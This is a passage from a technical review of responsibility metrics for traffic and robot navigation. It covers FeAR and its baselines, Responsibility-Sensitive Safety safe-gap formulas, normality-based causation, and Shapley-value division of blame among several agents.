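The analyst then repeats this with the actor's baseline acceleration instead of its actual one, and replaces the two counts in the formula with the two volumes. Clipping and the diagonal value work as before.

All the cells are the same size, so the continuous version still counts options, only many more of them. Dividing the options into cells introduces small errors. A cell that is partly safe counts as unsafe, so the total leaves out some narrow gaps. But a coarse division could miss a glancing collision, because the strongest accelerations in a cell lead to positions along an arc, and the hull around the four corners cuts across that arc.

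A more serious simplification is that the agents are point masses. They have a size for detecting collisions, but the direction they face has no effect. This suits a pedestrian, or a robot that can roll in any direction. However, a car's feasible action space also includes sideways accelerations, even though a car cannot slide sideways. George and colleagues acknowledge that applying the measure to vehicles will require a version that accounts for orientation and steering.

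The result also depends on the length of the window. An acceleration counts as feasible if it avoids a collision until the window closes, even if it leads into a wall a tenth of a second later. A longer window would include that collision, but would require assuming that everyone holds a single acceleration for longer than people usually do. Whatever the window's length, choices made before it opens, such as following too closely, enter only as starting conditions.

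### Why the choice of coordinates changes the number

The volume also depends on how one describes an acceleration. George and colleagues use its magnitude and direction. Its forward and sideways components would describe it equally well, but the cells would no longer be equal in size.

The possible accelerations can be represented as points on a disc, with zero at the centre and the maximum at the rim. Cells of equal width in magnitude and direction cover much less area near the centre than near the rim. A volume measured in magnitude and direction gives every cell the same weight, so gentle accelerations count for much more than they would if measured by area on the disc.

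Suppose an agent can accelerate in any direction, up to some maximum, and an actor then blocks every acceleration up to half that maximum. If the action space is measured by magnitude and direction, half of it is gone and FeAR is 0.5. If it is measured by area, FeAR is 0.25, because the blocked accelerations cover only a quarter of the disc of possible accelerations. If the actor instead blocks every acceleration above half the maximum, FeAR is still 0.5 by magnitude and direction, but 0.75 by area.

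Measuring the feasible share by area instead of in magnitude and direction can even change the sign of FeAR. Suppose that under the actor's baseline action the agent can safely use any acceleration up to 90 per cent of the maximum. Under the actor's actual action, it can use any acceleration from 20 per cent of the maximum up to the maximum, so it loses the gentlest options and gains the hardest ones. Measured in magnitude and direction, the feasible share falls from 0.9 to 0.8, which makes FeAR 0.11 and the actor assertive. Measured by area, the share rises from 0.81 to 0.96, which makes FeAR −0.19 and the actor courteous.

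Some methods of planning a vehicle's path use reachable sets, which are the positions an agent could occupy at a given time. George and colleagues prefer to count actions because several paths may lead to the same position, but they concede that with constant accelerations each final position corresponds to exactly one action. The area of ground that the agent could safely reach is then proportional to the area on the disc, so an analyst who measured lost options by area of ground would get 0.25 where FeAR gives 0.5.

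The extra weight on gentle accelerations comes from the choice of coordinates, not from data on how people move, though it has some justification because people mostly use gentle accelerations. The maximum acceleration also affects FeAR. If the hardest accelerations are all safe, raising the maximum adds safe options and lowers a positive FeAR. George and colleagues advise choosing the parameters to reflect what the agents can do and how far ahead they plan. Two FeAR values are comparable only if the analyst used the same coordinates, maximum and window for both.

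### Cutting in and following

George and colleagues tested the continuous version on a series of constructed scenes. In the scenes described here, the baseline is zero acceleration, so each agent would otherwise have kept its speed and heading.

In one scene, a robot makes a U-turn across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down to make room. The robot's turn rules out many of her low accelerations and makes her feasible volume 30 per cent smaller than the baseline, so the robot's FeAR towards her is 0.3. Her slowing down makes the robot's feasible volume 10 per cent larger, so her FeAR towards it is −0.1.

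The signs match what most people would probably say about who imposed on whom. The sizes are harder to check against intuition, because few people have a view on whether the robot took 30 per cent of her options or 15. The robot's value would probably have been lower if measured by area, because the accelerations she lost were gentle ones.

Three more scenes have one agent following another along the same line, as cars do in a lane.

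| Agent behind | Agent in front | FeAR of agent behind towards agent in front | FeAR of agent in front towards agent behind | Share of options kept by agent behind | Share of options kept by agent in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Speeds up | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speeds up | Speeds up | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Speeds up | Slows down slightly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The agent behind halves the options of the agent in front by speeding up, because the agent in front can no longer slow down safely. This measured reduction stays at 0.5 whether the agent in front pulls away or brakes. When the agent in front brakes, it also reduces the options of the agent behind, and the two collide. In that case, the agent behind accelerates three times as hard as the agent in front brakes.

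George and colleagues suggest that these values could help to divide the cost of a collision, with the damage to each vehicle treated separately. The rear vehicle would bear a 0.8 share of the cost of its own damage, and the front vehicle would bear 0.2. Each would bear a 0.5 share of the cost of the damage to the front vehicle.

I doubt an insurer could use the figures this way. A vehicle's share in its own damage is its diagonal value, which depends only on what the others did. The driver behind would have had the same 0.8 if she had braked as hard as she could, and all the figures in the column for her own damage would be the same whether she drove recklessly or carefully. Her acceleration appears in the other vehicle's column, as the 0.5.

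### Slowing down, speeding up and passing

FeAR can be higher for an agent that slows down than for one that speeds up, even though people tend to blame fast drivers for making things difficult for others. In another pair of scenes, two moving agents are on crossing paths. Agent 1's FeAR towards agent 2 is 0.1 when agent 1 slows down and −0.2 when it speeds up. Speeding up takes agent 1 out of agent 2's way quickly, while slowing down keeps it there and blocks more of agent 2's options.

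The result depends on timing. If agent 1 were due to reach the crossing after agent 2, slowing down would normally give agent 2 more room. FeAR also does not account for how severe a collision would be. An agent that clears the crossing at high speed gets full credit for the options it frees, although a crash at that speed would do more damage than a slower one.

In another scene, two agents accelerate past each other in opposite directions on paths that never cross. FeAR is 0.2 for the agent that accelerates harder and 0.1 for the other. Two standard measures of traffic safety are undefined here. Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if they carried on as they are, and these two would not collide. Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving the place where their paths cross and the other arriving there, and these paths don't cross.

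Each agent loses the option of veering into the space that the other passes through. This slightly restricts two people walking across a square. For two cars in opposite lanes, veering would be illegal and neither driver would want to do it, yet the lost option counts as much as any other. An analyst could exclude it by defining feasibility more strictly or by modeling the lane boundary as an obstacle.

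### Walls, lanes and third parties

Adding obstacles usually changes the FeAR values between agents as well as their options. George and colleagues took the scene in which the following agent and the one in front both speed up, and moved it into a corridor. They also added lane boundaries to a scene with three agents at an intersection. In both cases the FeAR values were higher than without the obstacles. Obstacles reduce the baseline volume, which is the denominator of the formula, so the same loss is a larger proportion of it.

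In the two-agent lane, suppose that roadworks close the lane one cell ahead of agent 2. If agent 1 stays, agent 2 can only step left, stay or step right. If agent 1 steps closer, two of these three moves remain. Agent 1's FeAR is then 0.33, twice its value for the same step on the open road.

Other agents can have the same effect as walls. In an intersection scene from George and colleagues' 2023 paper, one agent approaches another quickly from behind. Its FeAR towards the agent ahead is 0.7 if a third agent crosses in front and 0.4 if the third agent waits, even though the approach is the same in both cases.

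It makes sense for taking away one exit out of three to count for more than taking away one out of six. But this weighting also makes an actor's value depend on restrictions that it did not create and may not know about. A driver's value is 0.33 whether or not the driver can see the roadworks.

George and colleagues (2025) present the amplification as a general rule, but it has exceptions. It holds when an obstacle removes options that the actor would have left open. But if a fence stands between the pedestrian and the robot's path, the fence has already removed the options that the robot would have taken from her, so the robot's FeAR towards her is 0. Another agent that blocks the same options can also reduce the value to 0, which is why FeAR fails in cases of overdetermination.

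### From constructed scenes to recorded traffic

A full table of values takes a lot of computing. Each affected agent requires one volume for the actual actions, one for each actor's baseline action, and one for the case in which all the others take their baseline actions. With eight agents, that makes 72 volumes. If each volume involves 720 cells, ten intervals and seven other agents, the table requires about 3.6 million collision checks for a single window.

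According to the 2023 paper by George and colleagues, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents. The formula alone does not seem to imply this, because the number of volumes grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, and the number of checks roughly with the cube. Either way, both the 2023 and the 2025 papers describe the method as unsuitable for real-time use. An automated vehicle would need only its own row of the table to choose an action, but it would need a new row for every action it considers. George and colleagues propose training a learning system on FeAR values computed in advance, so that it can approximate them quickly on the road.

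Calculation speed matters less when an investigator works from recordings. George and colleagues suggest working out each road user's acceleration from its recorded trajectory and calculating FeAR for a chosen time window. Their own demonstrations, however, use scenes they constructed. In 2026, George and colleagues extended the grid version to groups of agents, again in simulation. They left real-life interactions to future research, which they expect to use the continuous version and agents that respond to norms.

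A recording would supply the positions, velocities and actual accelerations. The analyst would still have to choose the maximum acceleration, the length of the window and, for every road user, the action the others were entitled to expect.

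## The baseline action the agent is compared with

An actor's FeAR is measured relative to a baseline action, which George and colleagues call its *move de rigueur*. With a different baseline, the same movement can count as a favour instead of an imposition.

### One step under three norms

In the one-cell-wide lane described earlier, agent 1 is on the left and agent 2 is on the right, with one empty cell between them. Both agents step one cell to the right, and each agent's step leaves the other five safe moves. In their 2023 paper, George and colleagues score these steps against three baselines. In the first, both agents stay where they are. In the other two, both agents move right, by one cell in one baseline and by two in the other, as in a lane where cars are not supposed to stop.

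| Baseline for both agents | FeAR of agent 1 towards agent 2 | FeAR of agent 2 towards agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 |
| One cell right | (5 − 5)/5 = 0 | (5 − 5)/5 = 0 |
| Two cells right | (4 − 5)/4 = −0.25 | (6 − 5)/6 = 0.17 |

The physical situation is the same in every row, and only the norm differs. If the norm is to stay, agent 1 has moved closer to agent 2, so agent 2 can no longer step left. If the norm is to advance two cells, agent 1 has held back and made it safe for agent 2 to stay put. Agent 2's score changes in the opposite direction, because an agent in front helps the one behind by moving forward.

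Some verdicts stay the same when the norm changes. If agent 2 steps left, towards agent 1, it leaves agent 1 only three moves, fewer than under any of the three baselines. Agent 2's FeAR is 0.25, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the baseline, so it is assertive in all three cases.

The baseline also cannot change how an actor's possible actions rank in their effect on one other agent. Before clipping, FeAR is 1 minus the ratio of the actual count to the baseline count, so an action that leaves that agent more moves always scores lower. With several affected agents, the baseline can change the ranking. Suppose one manoeuvre leaves two neighbours six and three safe moves, and another leaves them four each. If the baseline counts are ten and four, the average FeAR is 0.325 for the first manoeuvre and 0.3 for the second. If the baseline counts are both five, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2, so the first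 manoeuvre now ranks as more considerate.

### What a baseline has to satisfy

George and colleagues set three requirements. The baseline actions must be consistent, meaning that nobody collides if everybody follows them. All agents must know their own baseline actions. And an agent that follows its baseline must have zero responsibility towards the others, which the formula guarantees. The baseline should also suit human habits and abilities. For example, driving straight through an intersection would be an inappropriate baseline where drivers have learned to stop.

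A set of baseline actions can express right of way. When two agents approach an intersection from the left and one from above, a baseline in which all three stay put gives none of them priority. If the baseline is instead for the agent from above to move two cells while the others wait, the vertical road has priority.

In the 2025 paper, the baseline can depend on every agent's starting position and speed, but not on what the others do during the time window. This fits the assumption that all agents choose at once. It also means a norm such as "brake if the car in front brakes" can take effect only in the next window.

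Constant speed and heading, the baseline for most of the 2025 scenes, is not always consistent. Two cars due to reach a crossing at the same time will collide if both keep their speed and heading. Under this baseline, each would score zero towards the other, although together they caused the crash.

### Yielding, holding one's line and keeping left

To see how norms affect the continuous version of FeAR, George and colleagues simulated one pedestrian (agent 1) walking head-on towards two others (agents 2 and 3). A social force model produced the movements. In such a model, pedestrians accelerate as if other people were pushing them away and a goal or a lane were pulling them in. The researchers used it to create three patterns:

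- Yielding: agents 2 and 3 move apart to let agent 1 through, and agent 1 slows down.
- Unyielding: everyone keeps closer to their original speed and heading.
- Yield-left: everyone moves to their own left.

Each of the three patterns served both as the pedestrians' actual behavior and as the norm, meaning the behavior people expected of them, which gives nine combinations. In three of these, the pedestrians did exactly what the norm required, so all the scores between them were zero.

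Pedestrians who yielded when the norm was to hold one's line scored as courteous, and those who held their line when the norm was to yield scored as assertive. Under the yield-left norm, pedestrians could step aside and still score as assertive. Agent 2 moved right to make room but scored as assertive towards agent 1, because it took up space that it would have left free by moving left. Agent 3 moved left, but not as far as the norm required, so it also scored as assertive.

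When everyone keeps left and the norm is one of the other two, agent 1 scores as assertive towards agent 3 because it avoided a collision. If agent 1 had gone straight ahead, as expected, it would have run into agent 2 and stopped it midway, and agent 2 would have taken fewer options from agent 3. This collision arises because FeAR changes only one agent's action at a time, so baseline actions that wouldn't collide if everyone followed them can still produce crashes in the comparison. An analyst should check for these crashes before treating a positive value as a criticism.

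The test shows that the scores change with the norm, but it doesn't show which norm real pedestrians hold. The social force model also doesn't guarantee collision-free motion, so an analyst who takes baselines from it has to check that they meet the consistency requirement in each scene.

### A driving norm with a formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the most developed attempt to express the norms of driving mathematically. It starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. A driver could not drive at all if she had to prepare for the worst that everyone else could physically do, so her duty depends on what she may reasonably assume about them.

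*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* formalises five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the paper derives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

safe gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

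Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's speed, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. After that, the rear car brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most c. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

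Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and c is 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres by accelerating. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 441/8 ≈ 55.1 metres to stop. The front car needs 400/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 40.4 metres.

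Most of this gap comes from assuming that the rear car may brake only half as hard as the front car. If b were also 8, the safe gap would be 12.8 metres. If there were no limit on the front car's braking, the gap would be 65.4 metres, as if the front car were already stationary. A cautious choice of c protects against more possible events but leads to very defensive driving. The paper therefore asks regulators to set the parameters, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads.

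RSS bases responsibility for a collision on whether each car makes the "proper response" when the gap becomes unsafe. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than c.

Cars in neighbouring lanes are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Two cars side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts towards the other, the danger begins when the sideways distance becomes unsafe. The drifting car then has to stop its sideways movement, and the car that kept to its lane only has to avoid moving towards it.

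Priority can change whether an agent is responsible, much as the baseline did in the two-agent lane. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian at a zebra crossing has a red light and steps out when an approaching car is too close to stop. The car is not responsible for hitting her, because it had priority and could assume she would wait. On a typical residential street, she would have priority, and cars would have to allow for her stepping out.

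*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rules for cars that follow each other or drive towards each other in one lane. Cars driving towards each other share responsibility for avoiding a collision.

### How researchers use and criticise RSS

Researchers still build on the model. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenes, calls RSS widely adopted, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS's distances and responses to driving functions that run outside the vehicle. Any delay in such a service adds to the response time. In the example above, increasing the response time from 0.5 to 1 second would increase the safe gap from 40.4 to 56.5 metres.

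*ScenePilot* also describes the distance formulas as intentionally conservative. This is desirable for cars on the road, but it makes the formulas less useful for finding scenes that are dangerous but survivable. The method therefore calculates a physical limit, which is the distance needed if cars react instantly and brake as hard as they can. For two cars travelling at 20 m/s that can both brake at 8 m/s², this limit is zero, so the entire 40.4 metres in the example comes from allowances for reaction time and gentler braking, which depend on judgements about what drivers owe one another.

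*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, notes that proper responses can reduce comfort and fuel efficiency. According to *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), RSS cannot guarantee that a car will keep its distance if its sensors miss the vehicle in front. This limits the safety guarantees RSS can provide for a real car, but it matters less when RSS is used as a baseline, because a norm can specify the right action even when a car fails to perceive that the norm applies.

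George and colleagues (2023) object that some people in mixed traffic will not know the proper response or will be unable to carry it out. This objection affects its use as a baseline, but George and colleagues' own baseline has the same difficulty because it also requires all agents to know what others expect of them.

### When leaving the norm helps someone

Under RSS, departing from the proper response can only count against a driver. George and colleagues (2025) object that departing from it sometimes benefits other people. Suppose the car braking for the child brakes harder than the limit of 8 m/s² and stops just short of her, and the car behind, which kept exactly the safe gap, runs into it. Under RSS, the front car is responsible for the collision because it broke its proper response towards the car behind. The rule about avoiding accidents doesn't excuse it, because that rule only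 covers manoeuvres within the same braking limit.

FeAR would compare the extra braking with a baseline of, say, 8 m/s². Its value would probably be negative towards the child and positive towards the driver behind, so the table would show both the benefit and the burden. George and colleagues suggest using the proper response as the *move de rigueur*, which would keep the norm but allow for helpful departures from it.

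They also argue that FeAR leaves agents freer than RSS does. This is only partly true, because a proper response in RSS is a range of actions, and a driver may choose any of them.

This makes it hard to use RSS as a baseline. FeAR requires a single baseline action, but a rear car that must brake at 4 m/s² or more complies at 4, 6 or 8. If the analyst takes 4 as the baseline, a driver who brakes at 8 may score as assertive towards whoever is behind her, even though she did what the norm required. When all the gaps are safe, there is no proper response to use as the baseline.

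RSS has one advantage over FeAR for an investigator, because it goes back to the moment when the gap became unsafe. It can therefore count tailgating that began long before the crash, which FeAR leaves out.

### Doing nothing, the usual thing or the best thing

An analyst who wants to avoid norms might compare the actor with an agent that does nothing. For a moving agent, doing nothing most naturally means keeping a constant speed and heading, which George and colleagues connect with Newton's first law. This baseline contains no traffic rules, and an analyst can calculate it from a recording. But people get too much credit for doing the minimum when they are compared with it. A driver who brakes for a stationary queue leaves the last car in it more options than if she had kept going, so she is rated as courteous when all she did was avoid a crash.

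Another way to leave others alone is to act so that nobody has to adjust their behavior. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* considers this interpretation of the duty of care and rejects it. An automated car that followed it would change lanes only into gaps so large that nobody else had to react, and in most societies it would block traffic.

The baseline could also be typical behaviour, which an analyst might estimate from data or a model of pedestrians. This would fit what people expect, but it would excuse common bad habits. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, a driver who does the same would score zero for responsibility. The analyst would also have to decide whether "typical" refers to drivers in general or to this driver, who may always tailgate.

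A third candidate is the best act available. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness uses this kind of baseline, comparing an act with the alternative against which it compares worst. In the two-agent lane, the best agent 1 can do for agent 2 is to move two cells back, which would leave agent 2 eight moves. Staying put then scores (8 − 6)/8, or 0.25, and stepping right scores (8 − 5)/8, or 0.38. With this baseline, no action could count as courteous, and an agent would be responsible whenever it did less than the most it could for others. When several people are affected, the best act for one may also be the worst for another.

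George and colleagues suggest that the baseline could be the action that the law doesn't penalise, the one that comes intuitively to people, or the default that engineers program into an automated vehicle. Ideally these would be the same action, but they may differ. If a manufacturer's default in an emergency is to stop in the lane, and the manufacturer is allowed to use that default as the baseline, then stopping on a motorway gets a responsibility score of zero. George and colleagues call the design of acceptable baselines an open challenge and recommend that people from several fields work on it.

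### Whether the measure is still causal

An investigator who establishes causal responsibility before considering fault wants the first step to be free of moral judgement. If the baseline is what the driver ought to have done, the measure of causal responsibility already includes part of the judgement about fault. The usual reply is that ordinary judgements about causes also depend on norms.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) describes a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. Her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. They would have lived if it had rained or if the neighbour had watered them, so the counterfactual test treats the weather and the neighbour alike. Yet some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, and others count both. They agree about what would have happened, so their disagreement must come from something else.

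Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are. To show that an action caused an outcome, one has to find a situation in which neither occurs, and they require that situation to be at least as normal as what actually happened. A cause ranks higher if the most normal such situation is more normal. An earlier proposal, Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), considered only situations more normal than the actual one.

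To show that braking for the child caused the rear-end collision, one has to imagine the car driving on with the child in the road. If driving on is less normal than braking, the braking doesn't count as a cause. The short gap behind the car does count, because a longer one would have been more normal. With hard braking as the baseline, FeAR gives the same result for the front car.

Experiments suggest that people reason in a similar way. Halpern and Hitchcock report studies in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if they thought it was morally wrong or if it broke a policy. Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe found the same effect for norms about how things should function. Halpern and Hitchcock also describe a debate about whether such norms matter more than how common the behaviour is. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) agrees that normality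 influences causal judgement, but objects to how Halpern and Hitchcock represent it and introduces norms as a separate notion.

Evidence about how people judge causes does not show how an investigator should judge them. In some of the studies, people were more likely to say that someone had caused harm if they had a low opinion of that person, a bias that a measure of causal responsibility ought to remove. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves leave open which factors should influence these judgements.

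A better argument is that once an analyst has chosen suitable variables, the equations of a causal model are objectively right or wrong, and norms affect only which of the resulting dependences people single out as causes. People often single out a cause to identify what should change, so it is reasonable for norms to play a part. People can also argue rationally about the norms, as lawyers do when they dispute what a defendant should have done.

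The same division works for FeAR. The number of safe moves that an actor's action leaves another agent is a physical fact, and so is the number that any alternative would have left. The norm only determines which alternative serves as the baseline. A FeAR value is therefore partly normative, but the counts behind it are not, and an investigator can report them for every baseline the parties propose. For agent 1's step to the right, she would report that it left agent 2 five safe moves and that the three baselines would have left six, five and four.

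## Outcomes that several agents cause together

A pedestrian stands in a corridor one cell wide. One robot is two cells to her left, a second is two cells to her right, and both drive three cells towards her. If she stays where she is, they hit her, and if she moves either way, she runs into one of them, so she has no safe move. If both robots had taken their baseline action of staying put, she could have stood still or taken one step in either direction.

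Yet each robot has a FeAR of 0 towards her, where FeAR is the share of her safe moves that the robot removes relative to its baseline. If the left robot had stayed put, the right one would still have driven through her cell and into the next, leaving her no safe move, and the same is true with the robots swapped. Her own diagonal value, the share of her options that she has kept, is also 0. By these values, nobody is responsible for her being trapped.

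Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that two or more agents each do enough to bring about the outcome alone. A better formula wouldn't help if it still changed only one agent's action at a time. Suppose a third robot is parked in a storeroom nearby. The pedestrian has zero safe moves whatever that robot does there, so it gets the same pair of zeros as the left robot. A measure that uses only such pairs cannot distinguish a robot that traps her from one that is switched off.

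### Changing a whole group's actions

In their 2026 paper, George and colleagues replace the actions of a whole group with baseline actions:

group FeAR = (count with the group's baseline actions − actual count) / count with the group's baseline actions

For the two robots this is (3 − 0)/3, or 1. Each robot has a FeAR of 0 on its own, but together they remove all three of the pedestrian's safe actions.

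An agent can then influence another in four ways:

- Solo influence: the agent's own FeAR is above zero.
- Coupled influence: every member of a group has a FeAR of zero, but the group's FeAR is above zero. The two robots are an example.
- Mediated influence: the agent's own FeAR is zero, but adding it to a group that is already assertive raises that group's FeAR.
- Mediated coupled influence: adding a group to another assertive group raises the FeAR, although adding any one of its members would not.

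As an example of mediation, suppose the pedestrian has a clear corridor ahead of her. One robot rolls out of a doorway into the cell directly behind her, and another comes up the corridor from six cells behind her and stops three cells behind her. She has five safe moves: staying, or going one to four cells forward. If only the doorway robot had stayed put, she would have had seven, because she could also have stepped back one or two cells. If only the other robot had stayed put, she would still have had five, because the doorway robot would still be in her way. If both had stayed put, she would have had nine. The doorway robot's FeAR is therefore 2/7, or 0.29, and the pair's is 4/9, or 0.44. The other robot's is 0 because the doorway robot mediates its influence.

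George and colleagues use an algorithm to sort the actors into tiers for each affected agent:

1. Set aside every actor whose own FeAR is negative.
2. Test the remaining actors singly, then in pairs, then in threes, and so on. Put each actor or group with a positive FeAR in the first tier and take its members off the list.
3. Replace the actions of everyone in the first tier with baseline actions. Among the actors still on the list, look for the smallest groups that raise the FeAR further, and put them in the second tier.
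4. Repeat until a round finds nobody.

In the corridor, the doorway robot goes in the first tier and the other robot in the second. Starting with small groups excludes bystanders, such as the robot parked in the storeroom. The definition alone would also count that robot and the two that trap the pedestrian as a coupled group of three.

The first step can itself cause the algorithm to miss a joint effect. Suppose that a robot's movement opens up one move for the pedestrian but blocks three others, which a second robot also blocks. The first robot's individual FeAR is negative, so the algorithm excludes it. The second robot's FeAR is zero, and the algorithm no longer has another robot to group it with. It therefore identifies neither robot as assertive, although together they have reduced the pedestrian's available moves by two.

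The tiers may also depend on the order of the tests. Suppose that robots A and B both block one move, and that B and C both block another. If the algorithm removes each pair from the list as soon as it finds it, as the published pseudocode seems to require, then testing A and B first puts C in the second tier, while testing B and C first puts A there.

### A robot among seven pedestrians

George and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians and crashes into four of them. The robot is assertive towards three pedestrians under individual FeAR and towards all seven under group FeAR.

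For each affected agent, they also ranked the others by assertiveness and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau between the rankings from individual FeAR and from the tiers ranged from 0.42 to 1.00. This range covers only six of the eight agents, because for the other two no individual FeAR was above zero and there was no ranking to compare. Individual FeAR fails completely in those two cases, so the range understates the disagreement.

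They then ran three kinds of simulation with eight agents at an intersection, with 250 cases of each kind. In the "aggressive" simulations, the agents started in random places and crossed forcefully. In the "directed" ones, they started on the left and moved gently to the right, and in the "random" ones, they started on the left and moved in any direction. The researchers counted how many more agents group FeAR identified as assertive than individual FeAR did. The difference was generally largest in the aggressive simulations and smallest in the random ones. It was smaller when the other agents were farther from the affected agent, though some group effects remained at larger distances in the aggressive simulations.

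The aggressive agents differed from the others in where they started and in how they moved, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of aggression. The baseline was always to stay put, so almost any movement counted as a departure from the norm. The agents also did not react to one another, as real pedestrians do when they slow down or step aside. The simulations show that individual FeAR can miss many influences in a crowd, but they do not measure how often it would miss them among pedestrians on a real pavement.

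### Dividing the total with the Shapley value

A group FeAR of 1 doesn't determine each robot's share. The usual way to divide the total is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. An agent's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the group could be assembled.

We can replace the two robots' actions in two orders. If we replace the left robot's action first, the pedestrian still has no safe move, so the left robot contributes 0. Then replacing the right robot's action restores all her options, so the right robot contributes 1. The other order reverses these contributions, so each robot averages 1/2. In the doorway example, the same calculation gives the doorway robot 0.37 and the other robot 0.08, which add up to the pair's 0.44 apart from rounding.

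The Shapley value also divides responsibility equally between two causes in the rear-end collision behind the car that braked for a child. There, changing either the hard braking or the short gap would have prevented the crash, whereas in the corridor, changing only one robot's action would not have changed the outcome.

| | Two robots trap a pedestrian | Hard braking and a short gap cause a crash |
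|---|---|---|
| Changing one agent at a time | 0 each | 1 each |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree, 1/(k + 1) | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

An insurer who only wants shares that add up to the bill may not mind this, but an investigator would lose important information. Either driver could have prevented the harm in the crash alone, while neither robot could have prevented the harm in the corridor by staying put. The investigator could keep this information by reporting the individual and group values alongside the shares.

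The calculation also requires a lot of computing. For *k* actors, it needs the count for every possible group, which takes 2^*k* counterfactuals for each affected agent, or 128 for seven actors and more than a million for 20. The tiering algorithm may need fewer, since it stops testing actors once it has placed them in a tier. But if nobody is assertive, it has to test every group it can form from the actors on its list.

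Its rankings are close to those from Shapley values. In the robot-crossing case, George and colleagues found a rank correlation (tau) of 0.93 to 1.00 between the two. They suggest using the tiers to identify which agents were assertive and Shapley values to divide any penalties. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit among successive actions instead of agents.

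### Three crashes in a driving simulator

*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the Shapley value to crashes. It starts from a record of what each vehicle did at each time step and scores each vehicle as follows.

1. Choose a time step and a group of vehicles. Put everyone where they actually were at that moment.
2. Let the group's members take the safest actions available to them in that step, while the other vehicles do what they actually did.
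3. From the next step onwards, let all the vehicles drive as safely as possible, and calculate the probability of a crash.
4. Repeat this for every group and time step, and add up the probabilities for each group.
5. Divide the result among the vehicles with the Shapley value, and rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.

The result is each vehicle's degree of responsibility, which differs from Chockler and Halpern's measure of the same name. Niu and colleagues calculated it for three crashes that they recreated in the driving simulator CARLA, based on a typology from the US road-safety regulator.

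| Crash | Degree of responsibility | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car that hits the pedestrian 1, other car 0 | 3 seconds |
| A car makes a U-turn and collides with a motorcycle that is going straight on; an SUV is in the motorcycle's lane | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, SUV 0 | 88 seconds |
| An SUV leaves a petrol station, merges onto a highway and collides with a truck | SUV 1, truck 0 | 2 seconds |

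The motorcyclist gets half the responsibility because he could have stopped, but the truck driver gets none because, according to Niu and colleagues, the truck had no alternative to carrying on in its lane. Her priority doesn't affect the result, as the method contains no rules about priority. If their model had allowed the truck to brake in time, she might have shared responsibility too. An agent's responsibility therefore depends largely on which actions the model makes available, much as it depends on the baseline in FeAR.

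The design also assigns no responsibility for early mistakes that perfect driving could still have corrected. In these three crashes, every action succeeds with certainty, so at each moment the collision is either avoidable or not. All the responsibility therefore comes from the single step in which it became unavoidable. A driver who had been speeding for a minute would score 0 for every step before that one.

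To save time when there are many vehicles, Niu and colleagues propose first discarding any vehicle that could not have lowered the risk by changing only its own action. This brings back the problem that the Shapley value solves. If the corridor robots can only advance or stop, neither robot alone could have helped the pedestrian, so the method would discard both. They also note that chain collisions after abrupt braking, like the one behind the car that braked for the child, will require further work.

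### The cost of acting together

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure has a similar problem with groups, since it assigns very little blameworthiness to fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) try to solve this problem in the case of 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least ten of them overfish.

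Friedenberg and Halpern calculate how much the group could have reduced the probability of the bad outcome by coordinating, for example by installing sensors or lobbying for a limit on catches. They then discount that reduction for the cost of coordinating, as the individual measure does for the cost of acting differently. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating is so difficult that the group is barely blameworthy. If they could easily have agreed on fines, the group's blameworthiness may be close to 1.

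This seems a reasonable distinction for traffic as well. Two strangers who squeeze a cyclist between them have only a second or two to react and cannot talk to each other. If the corridor robots belong to one company and share a network, coordination takes almost no effort, and the company would presumably be to blame for failing to arrange it. Group FeAR is 1 for the robots whether or not coordination is easy, because it does not depend on how hard it would have been to act differently.

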